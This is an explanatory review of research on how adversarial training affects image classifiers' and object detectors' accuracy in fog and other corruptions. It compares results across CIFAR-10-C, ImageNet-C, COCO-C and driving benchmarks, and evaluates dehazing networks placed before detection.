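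These numbers were calculated from the scattering formula, not measured in an experiment. Real cars have windows, wheels and shadows, some of which stand out by more than 51 steps. The attacker also has to alter the digital image, because a printed patch on the car would fade in the fog along with the car. Dehazing would restore some of the contrast but would also amplify the perturbation.

The same arithmetic shows that robustness can conflict with detection in fog. Changing the car's pixels in the foggy picture to the brightness of the road changes no pixel by more than 7 steps. A detector whose output never changes within a budget of 8 steps gives the same output for both pictures, so it either misses the car in the first or reports one on the empty road in the second. Adversarial training optimizes for this stability only around the training images, and in clear pictures few objects differ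 so little from their background. But a network that has learned to ignore differences of a few steps may also ignore them in fog, where a distant object differs from its background by only that much.

### Fog as the exception among corruptions

Most of the experimental evidence on this question comes from image classifiers, so the scores below are accuracies (the percentage of pictures labeled correctly), not AP. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) compared a Wide ResNet given ordinary training with one given adversarial training at a budget of 8/255. They tested both on CIFAR-10-C, which applies the common corruptions, at five severities each, to 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes.

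Adversarial training raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 76.3% to 80.9%. Much of the gain came from noise and blur. Accuracy rose from 59.3% to 82.8% on shot noise, which imitates the grain of a photograph taken in poor light, and from 51.1% to 80.2% on glass blur. In fog, however, it fell from 90.4% to 72.7%, and the loss was larger in denser fog. The adversarially trained classifier scored 86.8% in the lightest fog, compared with 94.9% for the ordinary one, and 44.2% in the heaviest, compared with 76.6%. The gap therefore grew from 8 points to 32, whereas a small, uniform loss of accuracy would have kept it roughly the same.

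Rusak, Schott and colleagues (2020), in *A simple way to make neural networks robust against diverse image corruptions*, found an effect in the same direction on ImageNet-C, which applies the corruptions to larger photographs in 1,000 classes. They tested adversarially trained networks that other groups had released. The ResNet-152 also had extra layers to remove noise from its features. The AlexNet had been trained against universal perturbations, in which a single pattern has to fool the network on many images. Each cell in the table gives accuracy after ordinary training, then after adversarial training, averaged over the five severities.

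| Classifier and test set | Fog | Contrast | Brightness | All corruptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wide ResNet, CIFAR-10-C (Ford and colleagues) | 90.4 → 72.7 | 92.2 → 77.0 | 94.0 → 87.1 | 76.3 → 80.9 |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet-C (Rusak and colleagues) | 45.8 → 5.8 | 39.1 → 7.8 | 68.0 → 51.1 | 39.2 → 29.1 |
| ResNet-152, ImageNet-C (Rusak and colleagues) | 49.1 → 4.6 | 42.8 → 9.3 | 71.2 → 58.8 | 45.0 → 35.0 |
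| AlexNet, ImageNet-C (Rusak and colleagues) | 18.1 → 4.3 | 14.7 → 4.8 | 43.5 → 36.5 | 21.1 → 22.2 |

Fog both lightens an image and reduces its contrast, and the brightness and contrast columns help to separate these effects. The brightness corruption lightens the whole image, while the contrast corruption pulls all the pixels towards a common grey. The ResNet-50 lost 17 points on brightness, hardly more than the 15 points it lost on clean images (from 75.2% to 60.5%), but it lost most of its accuracy on contrast and fog. The loss of contrast therefore seems to cause most of the damage and the change in brightness little, which fits the arithmetic of the 7-step outline.

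JPEG compression is an unlikely cause of the deficits of 40 points and more that Rusak and colleagues found with the ImageNet-C files, which are distributed as compressed JPEGs. Ford and colleagues tested a classifier trained on random noise. In the heaviest fog, it scored 11 points below the ordinary classifier on uncompressed images but less than 3 points below it on the JPEGs, so compression narrowed the gap.

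### Why the protection reaches noise

Ford and colleagues also offer an explanation of how a tiny budget can protect against heavy noise. Measure the distance between two pictures as the square root of the sum of the squared differences between their pixel values, with brightness running from 0 to 1. This is the L2 distance. Now add Gaussian noise, an independent random change to each pixel value with a typical size σ. For a linear classifier, which separates its classes with a flat boundary, the share μ of noisy copies that it gets wrong fixes the distance d from the original picture to the nearest mistake:

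d = −σ Φ⁻¹(μ)

Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. If the classifier gets 1% of noisy copies wrong at σ = 0.1, then Φ⁻¹(0.01) = −2.33 and the nearest mistake is 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23 away. A typical noisy copy is much further from the original, because a CIFAR-10 picture has 3,072 values and 0.1 × √3,072 = 5.54. Only a component of about 0.1 moves the copy towards the boundary or away from it, and the rest of the noise makes no difference to the answer.

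Pushing the boundary back a little therefore greatly reduces errors from noise. If adversarial training doubled d in this example, the error rate would drop from 1% to about two in a million. Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, but Ford and colleagues found that several classifiers came close to the formula on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet.

The argument depends on the noise being random. Fog shifts all the pixels in a region in the same direction, towards the fog's brightness, so its effects on neighbouring pixels do not cancel out. It can push an image well past a decision boundary that adversarial training has moved back by a few tenths. Ford and colleagues say the relationship is more complicated for corruptions other than noise.

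### High and low spatial frequencies

*A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues, 2019) gives a more specific explanation of the fog results, based on the fact that any picture is a sum of striped wave patterns. Broad stripes, which have a low spatial frequency, make up the general layout of light and dark, while narrow stripes, which have a high spatial frequency, make up fine texture and sharp edges. Natural pictures have most of their strength in the low frequencies.

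Yin and colleagues subtracted each clean CIFAR-10 picture from its corrupted version and measured the frequencies in the difference. For fog and contrast loss, the difference was mostly low-frequency. Gaussian noise was equally strong at all frequencies, which makes it a high-frequency corruption compared with natural pictures.

Yin and colleagues then added striped patterns to test pictures, one at a time and with the same L2 norm, and recorded how often an ordinary classifier, an adversarially trained one and one trained on Gaussian noise failed. The ordinary classifier made many errors at every frequency except the lowest. The other two made far fewer errors at high frequencies but more than the ordinary classifier at the very lowest. In a second test, which used random noise confined to a narrow band of the lowest frequencies, the ordinary classifier's error rate was less than half that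 of either of the others.

Yin and colleagues suggest that both kinds of training teach a network to rely less on fine detail and more on the broad layout. Ordinary classifiers can use fine detail that people hardly notice. In one experiment, the researchers trained and tested a network on ImageNet pictures with all but the highest frequencies removed. It still labelled more than half of them correctly, although people could hardly see anything in them. The perturbations that PGD finds against an ordinary classifier contain more high frequencies than natural pictures do, so a network can resist them partly by ignoring fine detail. It then depends more on the low frequencies, which fog disturbs most.

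The most direct support comes from an experiment without an attacker, in which Yin and colleagues trained a network on images filtered to remove high frequencies. On CIFAR-10-C, the filter lowered accuracy in fog from 90.0% to 81.9% but raised accuracy on Gaussian blur from 72.7% to 89.3%. On ImageNet-C, it lowered fog accuracy from 57.2% to 40.3%, while a filter that removed the lowest frequencies raised it to 64.6%. On the small CIFAR-10 images, this second filter lowered fog accuracy slightly, to 88.1%. Training on Gaussian noise lowered fog accuracy on ImageNet-C to 47.4%, but the ImageNet experiments did not include adversarial training.

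However, adversarial perturbations can also be low in frequency. When Yin and colleagues attacked the adversarially trained classifier with PGD, the resulting perturbations had a frequency profile much like that of natural images. The later stages of adversarial training therefore presumably include low-frequency changes, but only ones within the perturbation budget.

### Training on noise with fog's frequencies

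If fog hurts these networks because it disturbs low frequencies, training on low-frequency noise should help. To check this, Yin and colleagues generated random noise that matched the fog corruption's typical strength at each frequency, added it to the training images, and tested the classifier on fog from CIFAR-10-C.

The remedy made the classifier less accurate in fog. Accuracy fell from 96.1% with ordinary training to 90.9% at the lightest severity, from 94.0% to 81.2% at the middle one, and from 74.3% to 46.3% at the heaviest, almost as low as the 44.2% that Ford and colleagues measured after adversarial training. The training did help the classifier handle single low-frequency striped patterns, as intended.

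Yin and colleagues suggest that a network can learn to ignore high frequencies because natural images contain little high-frequency information, but cannot do the same with low frequencies, which carry most of the image. The formula for fog suggests a second reason. Fog multiplies an object's contrast by the transmission t, whereas added noise leaves that contrast in place. A network that has learned to discount broad, faint differences in brightness has therefore also learned to discount the differences that make an object visible in fog. No experiment here has separated the two reasons, but the failure shows that knowing a corruption's frequencies is not enough to design a defence against it.

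Other kinds of training did better. AutoAugment, a learned mixture of image transformations, raised accuracy in CIFAR-10-C fog from 90.0% to 94.6%, even though Yin and colleagues had removed its brightness and contrast operations. Training on all the benchmark's corruptions except fog gave 90.6%, almost no change. Rusak and colleagues found something similar on ImageNet-C. Their method trains a classifier on equal numbers of clean pictures and pictures with noise added by a second network, which learns to produce the most harmful noise. This raised average accuracy over all corruptions from 39% to about 50%, but accuracy in fog fell from 46% to 44%. Fog accuracy rose to 55% only when they also trained on stylised pictures, which are photographs with altered textures that push a network to recognise shapes.

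### Smaller budgets

Kireev, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2021) make the strongest case for adversarial training in *On the Effectiveness of Adversarial Training Against Common Corruptions*. They object that earlier groups tested whatever robust models were publicly available, without adjusting the perturbation budget. Those budgets suited defence against an attacker and could be much too large for recognising noisy or blurred images.

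Kireev and colleagues adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at many perturbation budgets. With the usual limit on each pixel value, a budget of 1/255 raised average accuracy over all corruptions from about 74.5% to 82.7%, while 8/255 left it at 73.8%. Ford and colleagues had a more favourable result at 8/255, which Kireev and colleagues attribute to differences in the network and training settings. Limiting the L2 distance instead worked slightly better. The best L2 radius, 0.1, changes each pixel value by less than half a brightness step when spread evenly over the image. Training with it lowered clean accuracy only from 95.1% to 93.6%.

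The next table gives their accuracies on CIFAR-10-C for several L2 radii, where a radius of 0 means ordinary training.

| Corruption | 0 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 88.5 | 86.7 | 80.8 | 77.5 | 71.5 | 61.5 | 54.1 |
| Contrast | 76.4 | 72.3 | 65.9 | 63.5 | 59.3 | 50.5 | 44.0 |
| Brightness | 93.3 | 93.2 | 93.0 | 92.0 | 90.2 | 85.4 | 79.0 |
| Frost | 80.6 | 84.4 | 87.5 | 86.9 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 71.5 |
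| Gaussian noise | 47.1 | 59.6 | 76.0 | 83.4 | 85.1 | 83.8 | 78.4 |
| Average of all 15 | 74.6 | 78.2 | 81.9 | 83.4 | 82.9 | 79.4 | 73.7 |

Accuracy in fog falls with each increase in radius, starting with the smallest one tested. At a radius of 0.1, the network had lost 11 points in fog and 1.5 on clean images, so lower clean accuracy accounts for only a small part of the loss in fog. Choosing a better radius answers the objection for most corruptions, but for fog and contrast the best radius in the table is zero.

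Fog's distance from the training budget does not by itself explain the loss of accuracy on fog, because other corruptions move a picture about as far without a large loss. Kireev and colleagues measured these L2 distances on CIFAR-10. Depending on severity, fog moves a picture by 2.8 to 10.2, at least 28 times the best training radius. Frost moves it by 6.9 to 11.4, but accuracy on frost improved by 6 points. Snow moves it by 2.9 to 12.2, and accuracy on snow also improved. Brightness moves it by 2.3 to 13.0, and accuracy hardly fell. The only other corruption with a large loss was contrast, which covers about the same distances as fog.

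Averaging results across kinds of weather can hide the loss in fog. Kireev and colleagues report that L2 adversarial training helps in all four corruption categories, including weather. But their own figures for snow, frost, fog and brightness average about 86.3% after ordinary training and 85.8% after adversarial training at a radius of 0.1, so the gains on snow and frost do not quite make up for the loss in fog.

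The evidence that fog is an exception is firm on CIFAR-10-C. Fog accuracy fell in all three studies that tested adversarial training there, and in the most careful study it fell at every perturbation radius. For ImageNet-100-C, a version with 100 classes, Kireev and colleagues give only averages over all corruptions. L2 adversarial training raised that average from 47.5% to 48.4%, a gain so small that fog accuracy could have risen or fallen. On the full ImageNet-C, Rusak and colleagues found that fog accuracy fell sharply, but they tested released models and did not tune the radius. A very small radius might reduce fog accuracy much less.

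AdvProp, a variant of adversarial training, almost avoided the loss of accuracy in fog even on CIFAR-10-C. It trains on both clean and perturbed images but gives each kind its own normalisation layers, which rescale the features inside the network. At test time it uses only the layers for clean images. In the experiments of Kireev and colleagues, AdvProp scored 88.2% in fog, compared with 88.5% for ordinary training, and raised the overall average to 82.9%, but its accuracy on the contrast corruption fell by 8 points. They did not include AdvProp in their attack tests, and since it sets aside the layers for perturbed images, it may lose much of the resistance that adversarial training is meant to provide.

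### From classifiers to detectors

All these results date from 2019 to 2021 and come from convolutional networks such as AlexNet, Inception and the ResNets, so they are not direct evidence about transformers or newer classifiers with much larger pre-training sets. They do bear on the adversarially trained detectors described above, because the best recipe starts from a ResNet-50 backbone already adversarially trained on ImageNet. A network of that kind fell to 5.8% accuracy in the fog of ImageNet-C. There is no obvious reason why further adversarial training on clear detection images would restore the backbone's sensitivity to faint contrasts.

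Confidence scores may add to the problem. Kireev and colleagues found that adversarial training made classifiers less overconfident on corrupted images. On CIFAR-10-C, the average gap between confidence and accuracy shrank from 16.6 points to 10.5. This is an improvement for a classifier, but a detector with a fixed confidence threshold could discard more boxes.

As in COCO-C, the fog in these benchmarks is equally thick across the whole picture, and a CIFAR-10 picture usually shows one object that fills most of the frame. On a foggy road, nearby vehicles keep most of their contrast (82% at 10 metres, for a fog density of 0.02 per metre). A detector with the same weakness would probably still find those vehicles but miss distant ones.

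## How adversarially trained detectors score on corrupted and bad-weather images

A classifier's weakness in fog may disappear when it becomes the backbone of a detector, because training on detection data changes the backbone again. Chen, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *Robust and Accurate Object Detection via Adversarial Learning*, tested how much of a backbone's behaviour remains after this training. They started from an ImageNet classifier trained with AdvProp, which uses separate normalisation layers for clean and perturbed images. Its error score on ImageNet-C was 6.1 points lower than an ordinary classifier's. They then made it the backbone of EfficientDet, a family of one-stage detectors, and trained the whole detector on COCO for up to 300 passes through the data. On COCO and COCO-C, the resulting detector did about as well as one with an ordinary backbone, and sometimes worse.

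If training on COCO can remove an advantage under corruption, it might also remove a weakness in fog, although this is less likely with Li, Chen and Hu's recipe, which limits how much the backbone changes. Classifier results therefore can't establish how an adversarially trained detector behaves in fog, so the evidence has to come from detectors.

### Det-AdvProp and its weak attacks

Because the gain from the backbone was lost, Chen and colleagues trained the detector itself on the perturbed images. Their method, Det-AdvProp, combines AdvProp with MTD's selection rule.

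The separation of clean and perturbed images happens in batch normalisation. A batch normalisation layer subtracts the average of each feature and divides by its spread, and it stores running values of both for use after training. Perturbed images shift these statistics. Det-AdvProp therefore keeps a main set of normalisation layers for clean images and an auxiliary set for perturbed ones, while both kinds of image share all the other weights. One training step runs as follows:

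1. Using the auxiliary layers, compute the gradient of the classification loss and change every pixel value by ε in the direction that raises this loss. Do the same separately for the box loss. This gives two perturbed versions of the image, x_cls and x_loc.
2. Compute the total detection loss for both versions and keep the one with the higher loss, x̂.
3. Run the clean image x through the main layers and x̂ through the auxiliary layers.
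4. Update the weights to lower the sum L(x) + L(x̂).

After training, Chen and colleagues discard the auxiliary layers, so the finished detector is no larger or slower than an ordinary one. Training takes about three times as much computation.

The attacks are deliberately weak. In the main experiments, ε is 1/255, an eighth of the value used in most PGD tests, and the attack takes a single step from a random start. The attack is even weaker for the three smallest detectors because it pushes the output towards randomly chosen wrong labels instead of raising the loss on the true ones. The table gives mAP on clean COCO images and average mAP on COCO-C across all 15 corruptions and five severities.

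| Detector | COCO, ordinary | COCO, Det-AdvProp | COCO-C, ordinary | COCO-C, Det-AdvProp | COCO-C, Det-AdvProp and AutoAugment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientDet-D0 | 34.3 | 34.7 | 21.4 | 22.2 | 22.7 |
| EfficientDet-D1 | 40.2 | 40.5 | 24.4 | 25.6 | 26.7 |
| EfficientDet-D2 | 43.5 | 43.8 | 26.7 | 27.6 | 28.9 |
| EfficientDet-D3 | 46.8 | 47.6 | 28.8 | 30.8 | 32.0 |
| EfficientDet-D4 | 49.3 | 49.8 | 30.1 | 32.8 | 33.9 |
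| EfficientDet-D5 | 51.3 | 51.8 | 31.4 | 33.7 | 35.0 |

On its own, Det-AdvProp adds 0.3 to 0.8 points on COCO and 0.8 to 2.7 on COCO-C. The larger gains in Chen and colleagues' abstract, up to 1.1 points on COCO and 3.8 on COCO-C, also include the effect of AutoAugment. Training D1 and D3 in the ordinary way for three times as long did not change their COCO-C scores, so longer training does not explain the improvement under corruption.

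Unlike the adversarially trained classifiers, these detectors did not lose accuracy in fog. Chen and colleagues report that the detectors scored higher than ordinarily trained ones on all 15 corruptions, including fog and contrast. The largest gains were 4.36 points on Gaussian noise and 4.08 on shot noise, so the gain in fog was smaller. This fits the classifier experiments of Kireev and colleagues, in which AdvProp was almost the only form of adversarial training that did not reduce accuracy in fog. The main normalisation layers never process a perturbed image, which may protect the network's response to faint contrasts.

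The same feature and the use of training changes of only one brightness step make Det-AdvProp unsuitable as a defence. Chen and colleagues use the perturbed images as data augmentation, meaning altered copies that enlarge the training set. They tested robustness to corruptions and to a change of dataset, but not to attacks, so their results don't show whether a detector can resist PGD and still work in fog.

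Their comparison with ordinary adversarial training addresses that question more directly. They trained two detectors with MTD at the same budget of 1/255, without separate normalisation layers. On clean COCO images, D1 fell from 40.2 to 38.0 and D3 from 46.8 to 45.3. On COCO-C, D1 rose from 24.4 to 24.7 and D3 from 28.8 to 29.9. Both detectors became less sensitive to corruption, keeping 65% and 66% of their clean scores instead of about 61%, but their lower clean scores offset most of the benefit. Adversarial training at budgets of 4/255 or 8/255 reduces clean accuracy far more, so gains this small could easily become losses. The COCO-C averages also don't show how MTD performed in fog, because an average over 15 corruptions can rise while fog accuracy falls, as it did for the classifiers.

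In an ablation on the larger detectors, D4 scored 32.6 on COCO-C when Chen and colleagues attacked only the classification loss during training, and 31.7 when they attacked only the box loss. D3 and D5 showed the same order, with gaps of half a point. Corruption therefore seems to disturb the labels and their confidence more than the position of the boxes. Attacking the total loss gave 32.7, against 32.8 for the full method, so keeping the stronger image adds little here. Adding a third set of normalisation layers, so that class attacks and box attacks each had their own, made the detectors slightly less accurate on clean images than Det-AdvProp and no better on COCO-C.

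### A driving detector that improves on everything but fog and snow

Kotyan and Vargas (2023) report the most specific result on fog in *Towards Improving Robustness Against Common Corruptions in Object Detectors*. They trained Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone on BDD100K, a large set of driving scenes, and tested it on 19 synthetic corruptions, the usual 15 plus four more.

Their method, adversarial contrastive learning, adds a second goal to adversarial training. For each image, a PGD-style attack produces a perturbed version. The network learns to give the correct answer for both, as in other forms of adversarial training. A small extra network also turns the backbone's features for each image into a vector, and a contrastive loss pulls the vectors of the clean and perturbed versions together while pushing other images away:

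L_con = −log( exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s⁻/τ) )

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between the vectors of an image and its perturbed version, each s⁻ is the similarity to a different image, and τ is a constant that sets how sensitive the loss is to differences. The loss is low when an image resembles its own perturbed version much more than it resembles any other image. Training minimises a weighted sum of this loss and the ordinary one. The feature-alignment method of Xu and colleagues also pulls the features of clean and attacked images together, but it has no term that pushes different images apart.

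The table gives mAP for a selection of the corruptions.

| Test images | Standard training | Adversarial contrastive learning |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 43.0 | 47.9 |
| Gaussian noise | 25.8 | 33.8 |
| Frost | 39.0 | 46.4 |
| Brightness | 40.3 | 46.1 |
| Contrast | 32.1 | 46.1 |
| Snow | 38.1 | 28.0 |
| Fog | 33.3 | 27.2 |
| Average of all 19 corruptions | 31.1 | 36.7 |

Adversarial training raised the detector's score on 17 of the 19 corruptions and lowered it only on snow and fog. The drop in fog is larger as a share of the clean-image score, because the adversarially trained detector does better on clean images. The standard detector kept 77% of its clean-image score in fog and 89% in snow, while the adversarially trained one kept 57% and 58%. Someone who saw only the average across corruptions would miss these losses and conclude that the training had made the detector safer in bad weather.

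Kotyan and Vargas suggest that snow and fog differ most from the perturbations used in training and can hide small objects completely. The first explanation is plausible, but the second can't account for the drop, since the same objects were hidden from the standard detector, which scored higher.

The detector gained 14 points on contrast and scored almost as well as on clean images. This complicates the account based on classifiers, which lost accuracy on both fog and contrast. One possible reason is that contrastive learning usually trains on randomly recoloured copies of each image, and Kotyan and Vargas's algorithm starts from transformed images. If those transformations included changes of contrast, the detector had trained on images very similar to the test images. The fog corruption also adds an uneven cloudy texture, so training on uniform contrast loss would not necessarily help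 with fog.

The experiment is one training run on one detector, with no ablation to separate the effects of the perturbations and the contrastive loss. The five-point gain on clean images is unusual for adversarial training and suggests that something other than resistance to attacks improved the detector. The paper's results section gives no perturbation budget or scores under attack, so the experiment doesn't establish that the detector resists PGD. It does show that training against perturbations can lower a detector's score in fog while raising the average.

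### Natural images in COCO-O

Synthetic fog of this kind ignores distance, so photographs of real weather are a better test. Mao and colleagues used COCO-O, their collection of web images, to compare three detectors designed for robustness with the same types of detector without the added methods. The three were Det-AdvProp, RobustDet, and a Faster R-CNN also trained on stylised pictures.

Because a better detector usually does better everywhere, Mao and colleagues also compute an "effective robustness". They fitted a straight line to 11 classic detectors and found that each point of mAP on COCO goes with about 0.45 points on COCO-O. Effective robustness is what remains of the COCO-O score after subtracting this expected part:

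ER = mAP on COCO-O − 0.45 × mAP on COCO

| Detector and added method | Change on COCO | COCO-O, before → after | Effective robustness, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, stylised pictures | −0.7 | 16.4 → 20.4 | −0.41 → 4.12 |
| EfficientDet-D1, Det-AdvProp | +0.6 | 22.0 → 22.9 | 3.86 → 4.56 |
| SSD, RobustDet | −11.0 | 18.7 → 13.7 | −0.18 → −0.28 |

By Mao and colleagues' own measure, RobustDet did worse on unusual images because it was a worse detector overall, and the method gave it no particular weakness there. It scored 11 points below the baseline SSD on COCO. The fitted line predicts that a drop of that size would come with a 4.95-point drop on COCO-O, and the actual drop was 5.0. Their conclusion that a detector built to resist attacks generalises poorly to natural shifts is therefore stronger than this result supports. The baseline is also uncertain. Mao and colleagues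 list another SSD at 29.5 on COCO and 13.6 on COCO-O without explaining why it differs from the one in this comparison, and RobustDet scores slightly higher than this second SSD on both datasets.

RobustDet is a poor example of a robust detector, since Li, Chen and Hu later broke it with smaller attack steps. The scores in this comparison are averages over six kinds of image: weather, sketches, cartoons, paintings, tattoos and handmade objects. Stylised pictures could well help most with paintings and cartoons, so the four-point gain from training on them may be weak evidence of improvement in fog.

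Mao and colleagues report weather scores separately for ordinary detectors, and weather is the easiest of the six kinds of image. Faster R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone scored 25.1 on weather images and 37.4 on COCO. With PVTv2-B2, a transformer backbone, it scored 37.8 on weather and 45.6 on COCO, keeping 83% of its COCO score, compared with 67% for ResNet-50. Pre-training the ResNet-50 on a larger version of ImageNet raised the weather score to 30.1 but the COCO score only to 38.9. Across all six kinds of image, changing the backbone added 8.5 points, while Det-AdvProp added 0.9. In these 2023 results, the backbone and pre-training data mattered far more for natural shifts than training on weak attacks did.

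### Sixty-one detectors under attack and under corruption

*SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* (2025), a larger and more recent comparison, tests whether detectors that hold up under attack also hold up under corruption. Researchers at the University of Mannheim and the Max Planck Institute for Informatics evaluated 61 detectors, from Faster R-CNN to recent transformer models such as Co-DETR and MM Grounding DINO. They attacked the detectors with PGD and BIM, a version of PGD without the random start, for 20 steps at a budget of 8/255. Each step was about a third of the budget, close to the quarter that Li, Chen and Hu found most damaging.

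The researchers also tested each detector on the 15 corruptions of COCO-C and eight from 3D Common Corruptions, all at the middle severity. The 3D set uses each pixel's distance, estimated where no measurement exists, so its fog can vary with depth. The researchers then summarized each detector's results by its lowest mAP under any attack and its lowest mAP under any corruption.

On COCO, a detector's score under attack did not correlate with its score under corruption, but its clean score correlated strongly with the latter. Transformer backbones clearly outperformed most convolutional ones under corruption, but only slightly under attack. In one example image, PGD made a Deformable DETR report objects that were not there, while depth-based fog made it miss most of the real objects.

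The missing correlation is weak evidence because the worst-case scores under corruption are so low. Detectors seem to fail completely under a few of the 3D corruptions, which the researchers list as fog and two kinds of motion blur. Suppose one detector scores 30 under every other corruption and another scores 15, but both score 1 in the depth-based fog. Both then get a worst-case score of 1, which hides the difference between them. Scores that are nearly all close to zero can hardly correlate with anything. The researchers write that they can hardly draw any conclusions about this relationship from such low scores, although they also say that their findings stay the same when they use averages instead of the worst case.

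Scores under attack have a similar problem. An undefended Faster R-CNN scores close to zero even at half this attack budget. In the study's tests of semantic segmentation, which labels every pixel instead of drawing boxes, the researchers found attacks of this size too strong to reveal correlations because almost every model failed. Scores varied somewhat more among the detectors, and a few large models stood out.

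None of the benchmark's detectors is adversarially trained. The appendix discusses adversarially trained models only for segmentation and reports only their scores on clean and attacked images. Small differences among 61 undefended detectors can't show how training against PGD would change one of them. The benchmark does show that recent detectors, including some that do well on clean images, remain vulnerable to depth-based fog.

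### Direct tests in fog

None of these four studies uses RTTS, Foggy Cityscapes or DAWN to test a detector shown to resist PGD. Two come close. One tests a driving detector in fog simulated without depth information, but does not measure its resistance to attacks. The other tests a non-robust detector on a set of photographs that mixes fog with sketches and tattoos. The detectors that resist strong attacks, trained with Li, Chen and Hu's recipe, were tested on clean and attacked images from PASCAL VOC and COCO.

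Synthetic results might fill part of this gap if they predicted performance in real weather. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* tests this for segmentation models trained on Cityscapes, comparing their scores under synthetic corruption with their scores on ACDC, a set of real street scenes in fog, rain, snow and darkness. The average score over all corruptions correlated strongly with the ACDC score, as did the score in synthetic snow, but the score in synthetic fog correlated only weakly. This is not surprising, because ACDC mixes four conditions, but a detector's score in COCO-C fog is still a poor substitute for a test in real fog.

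A direct test would compare two detectors with the same architecture, one trained normally and the other adversarially. It would first confirm that the adversarially trained detector resists a PGD attack with small steps. It would then score both detectors in fog of known density, with separate scores for near and distant objects, because contrast calculations suggest that the gap between their scores should widen with distance. Foggy Cityscapes already has the labels and fog densities for this test, and RTTS could show whether the result holds in real haze.

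## Dehazing the image before detection

Dehazing tries to repair the image before detection, whereas adversarial training prepares the detector for damaged images. In the usual pipeline, a dehazing network passes its output to a detector trained on clear images. Different groups can develop the two networks, and training the detector requires no labelled foggy images.

In principle, dehazing means solving the atmospheric scattering model for the clear scene:

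J = A + (I − A) / t

The camera records only I, so the program has to estimate the fog's brightness A and each pixel's transmission t from a single image. The dark channel prior (DCP), a widely used method from 2009, assumes that most small regions of a clear outdoor photograph contain pixels that are nearly black in at least one colour channel. If the darkest value in a region is well above black, DCP attributes the difference to fog and calculates t from it. The assumption fails on white vans and pale sky, which are bright without any fog. Neural networks instead learn the correction from pairs of clear photographs and synthetic foggy versions. Some estimate the terms of the formula, and others output the clear image directly.

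*Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a review of the field, distinguishes haze, which attenuates the information in an image, from thick cloud, which destroys it. Very dense fog comes close to destroying it too. In the earlier worked example, a car that is 51 brightness steps darker than the road in clear air is about 7 steps darker when seen through 100 metres of fog. At 200 metres the difference is less than one step, and rounding to whole numbers can erase it. A generative network can still fill in plausible detail there, but that detail comes from its training data.

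### Image quality and detection accuracy

Researchers usually score a dehazing network by comparing its output with the true clear photograph. Peak signal-to-noise ratio (PSNR), given in decibels, depends only on the mean squared error (MSE) of the pixel values:

PSNR = 10 log₁₀(255² / MSE)

A typical error of 25.5 brightness steps gives 20 dB, and one of 8 steps gives about 30 dB. Structural similarity (SSIM) compares the two images in small windows and averages the results. For a window x in one image and y in the other,

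SSIM = [(2 μ_x μ_y + C₁) / (μ_x² + μ_y² + C₁)] × [(2 σ_xy + C₂) / (σ_x² + σ_y² + C₂)]

Here μ is the mean brightness of a window, σ² is its variance, σ_xy is the covariance of the two windows, and C₁ and C₂ are small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1.

Both measures average over the whole image, whereas a detector depends on the few regions that contain objects. Suppose one dehazing network makes every pixel 20 steps too dark but reproduces the scene perfectly otherwise. Its PSNR is 22 dB, although all the edges are intact. A second network's only error is to paint over a distant car with the colour of the road. If the car covers a thousandth of the image and differed from the road by 51 steps, the PSNR is 44 dB, even though no detector can find the car.

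Real dehazers showed a similar mismatch. In *Improved Techniques for Learning to Dehaze and Beyond*, Liu, Zhao and colleagues (2018) used several to process images for detectors trained on clear photographs, and tested the pipelines on RTTS without retraining. DCP raised Faster R-CNN from 54.1 to 56.7 mAP. SSD stayed within 0.3 points of its original 55.6 with every dehazer. RetinaNet fell from 53.1 to 41.9 with AOD-Net, an early dehazing network whose output is smooth and low in contrast. A newer network that restores images better raised RetinaNet only to 54.3.

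Mask R-CNN was the exception, scoring 45.7 without dehazing and 62.6 after a network called MSCNN had dehazed the images. Liu and colleagues do not discuss this increase, and the two scores come from separate sets of experiments, so the detectors may not have been identical.

### Nine dehazers in front of a drone detector

In a more recent comparison using the HazyDet drone images, Feng and colleagues trained a Faster R-CNN only on clear drone photographs, then ran nine dehazing methods on the hazy test images before detection. The table lists the methods in order of PSNR, which they could compute only for synthetic haze because the real hazy photographs have no clear counterpart.

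| Dehazing method | PSNR (dB) | SSIM | mAP, synthetic haze | mAP, real haze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 39.5 | 21.5 |
| GridDehaze | 12.66 | 0.713 | 38.9 | 19.6 |
| MixDehazeNet | 15.52 | 0.743 | 39.9 | 21.2 |
| RIDCP | 16.15 | 0.718 | 44.8 | 24.2 |
| DCP | 16.98 | 0.824 | 44.0 | 20.6 |
| DehazeFormer | 17.53 | 0.802 | 42.5 | 21.9 |
| DSANet | 19.01 | 0.751 | 40.8 | 22.4 |
| FFA | 19.25 | 0.798 | 41.2 | 22.0 |
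| gUNet | 19.49 | 0.822 | 42.7 | 22.2 |
| C2PNet | 21.31 | 0.832 | 42.9 | 22.4 |

For seven of the nine methods, mAP on synthetic haze rises with PSNR, with only DehazeFormer out of order. The other two, RIDCP and DCP, give the best detection on synthetic haze, though their PSNRs are the third and fourth lowest. RIDCP builds its output from a learned codebook of features from high-quality images. This may give the detector something that resembles a clear photograph, even where the colours differ from the actual scene's.

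On real haze, three of the nine methods lowered the score and five raised it by less than a point. DCP gained 4.5 points on synthetic haze but lost 0.9 on real haze, possibly because the synthetic images follow the formula that DCP inverts. Differences of a point are unreliable because the real test set has only 200 images, and the mean gives the truck and bus classes, with 142 and 179 objects, the same weight as the car class, with 5,222.

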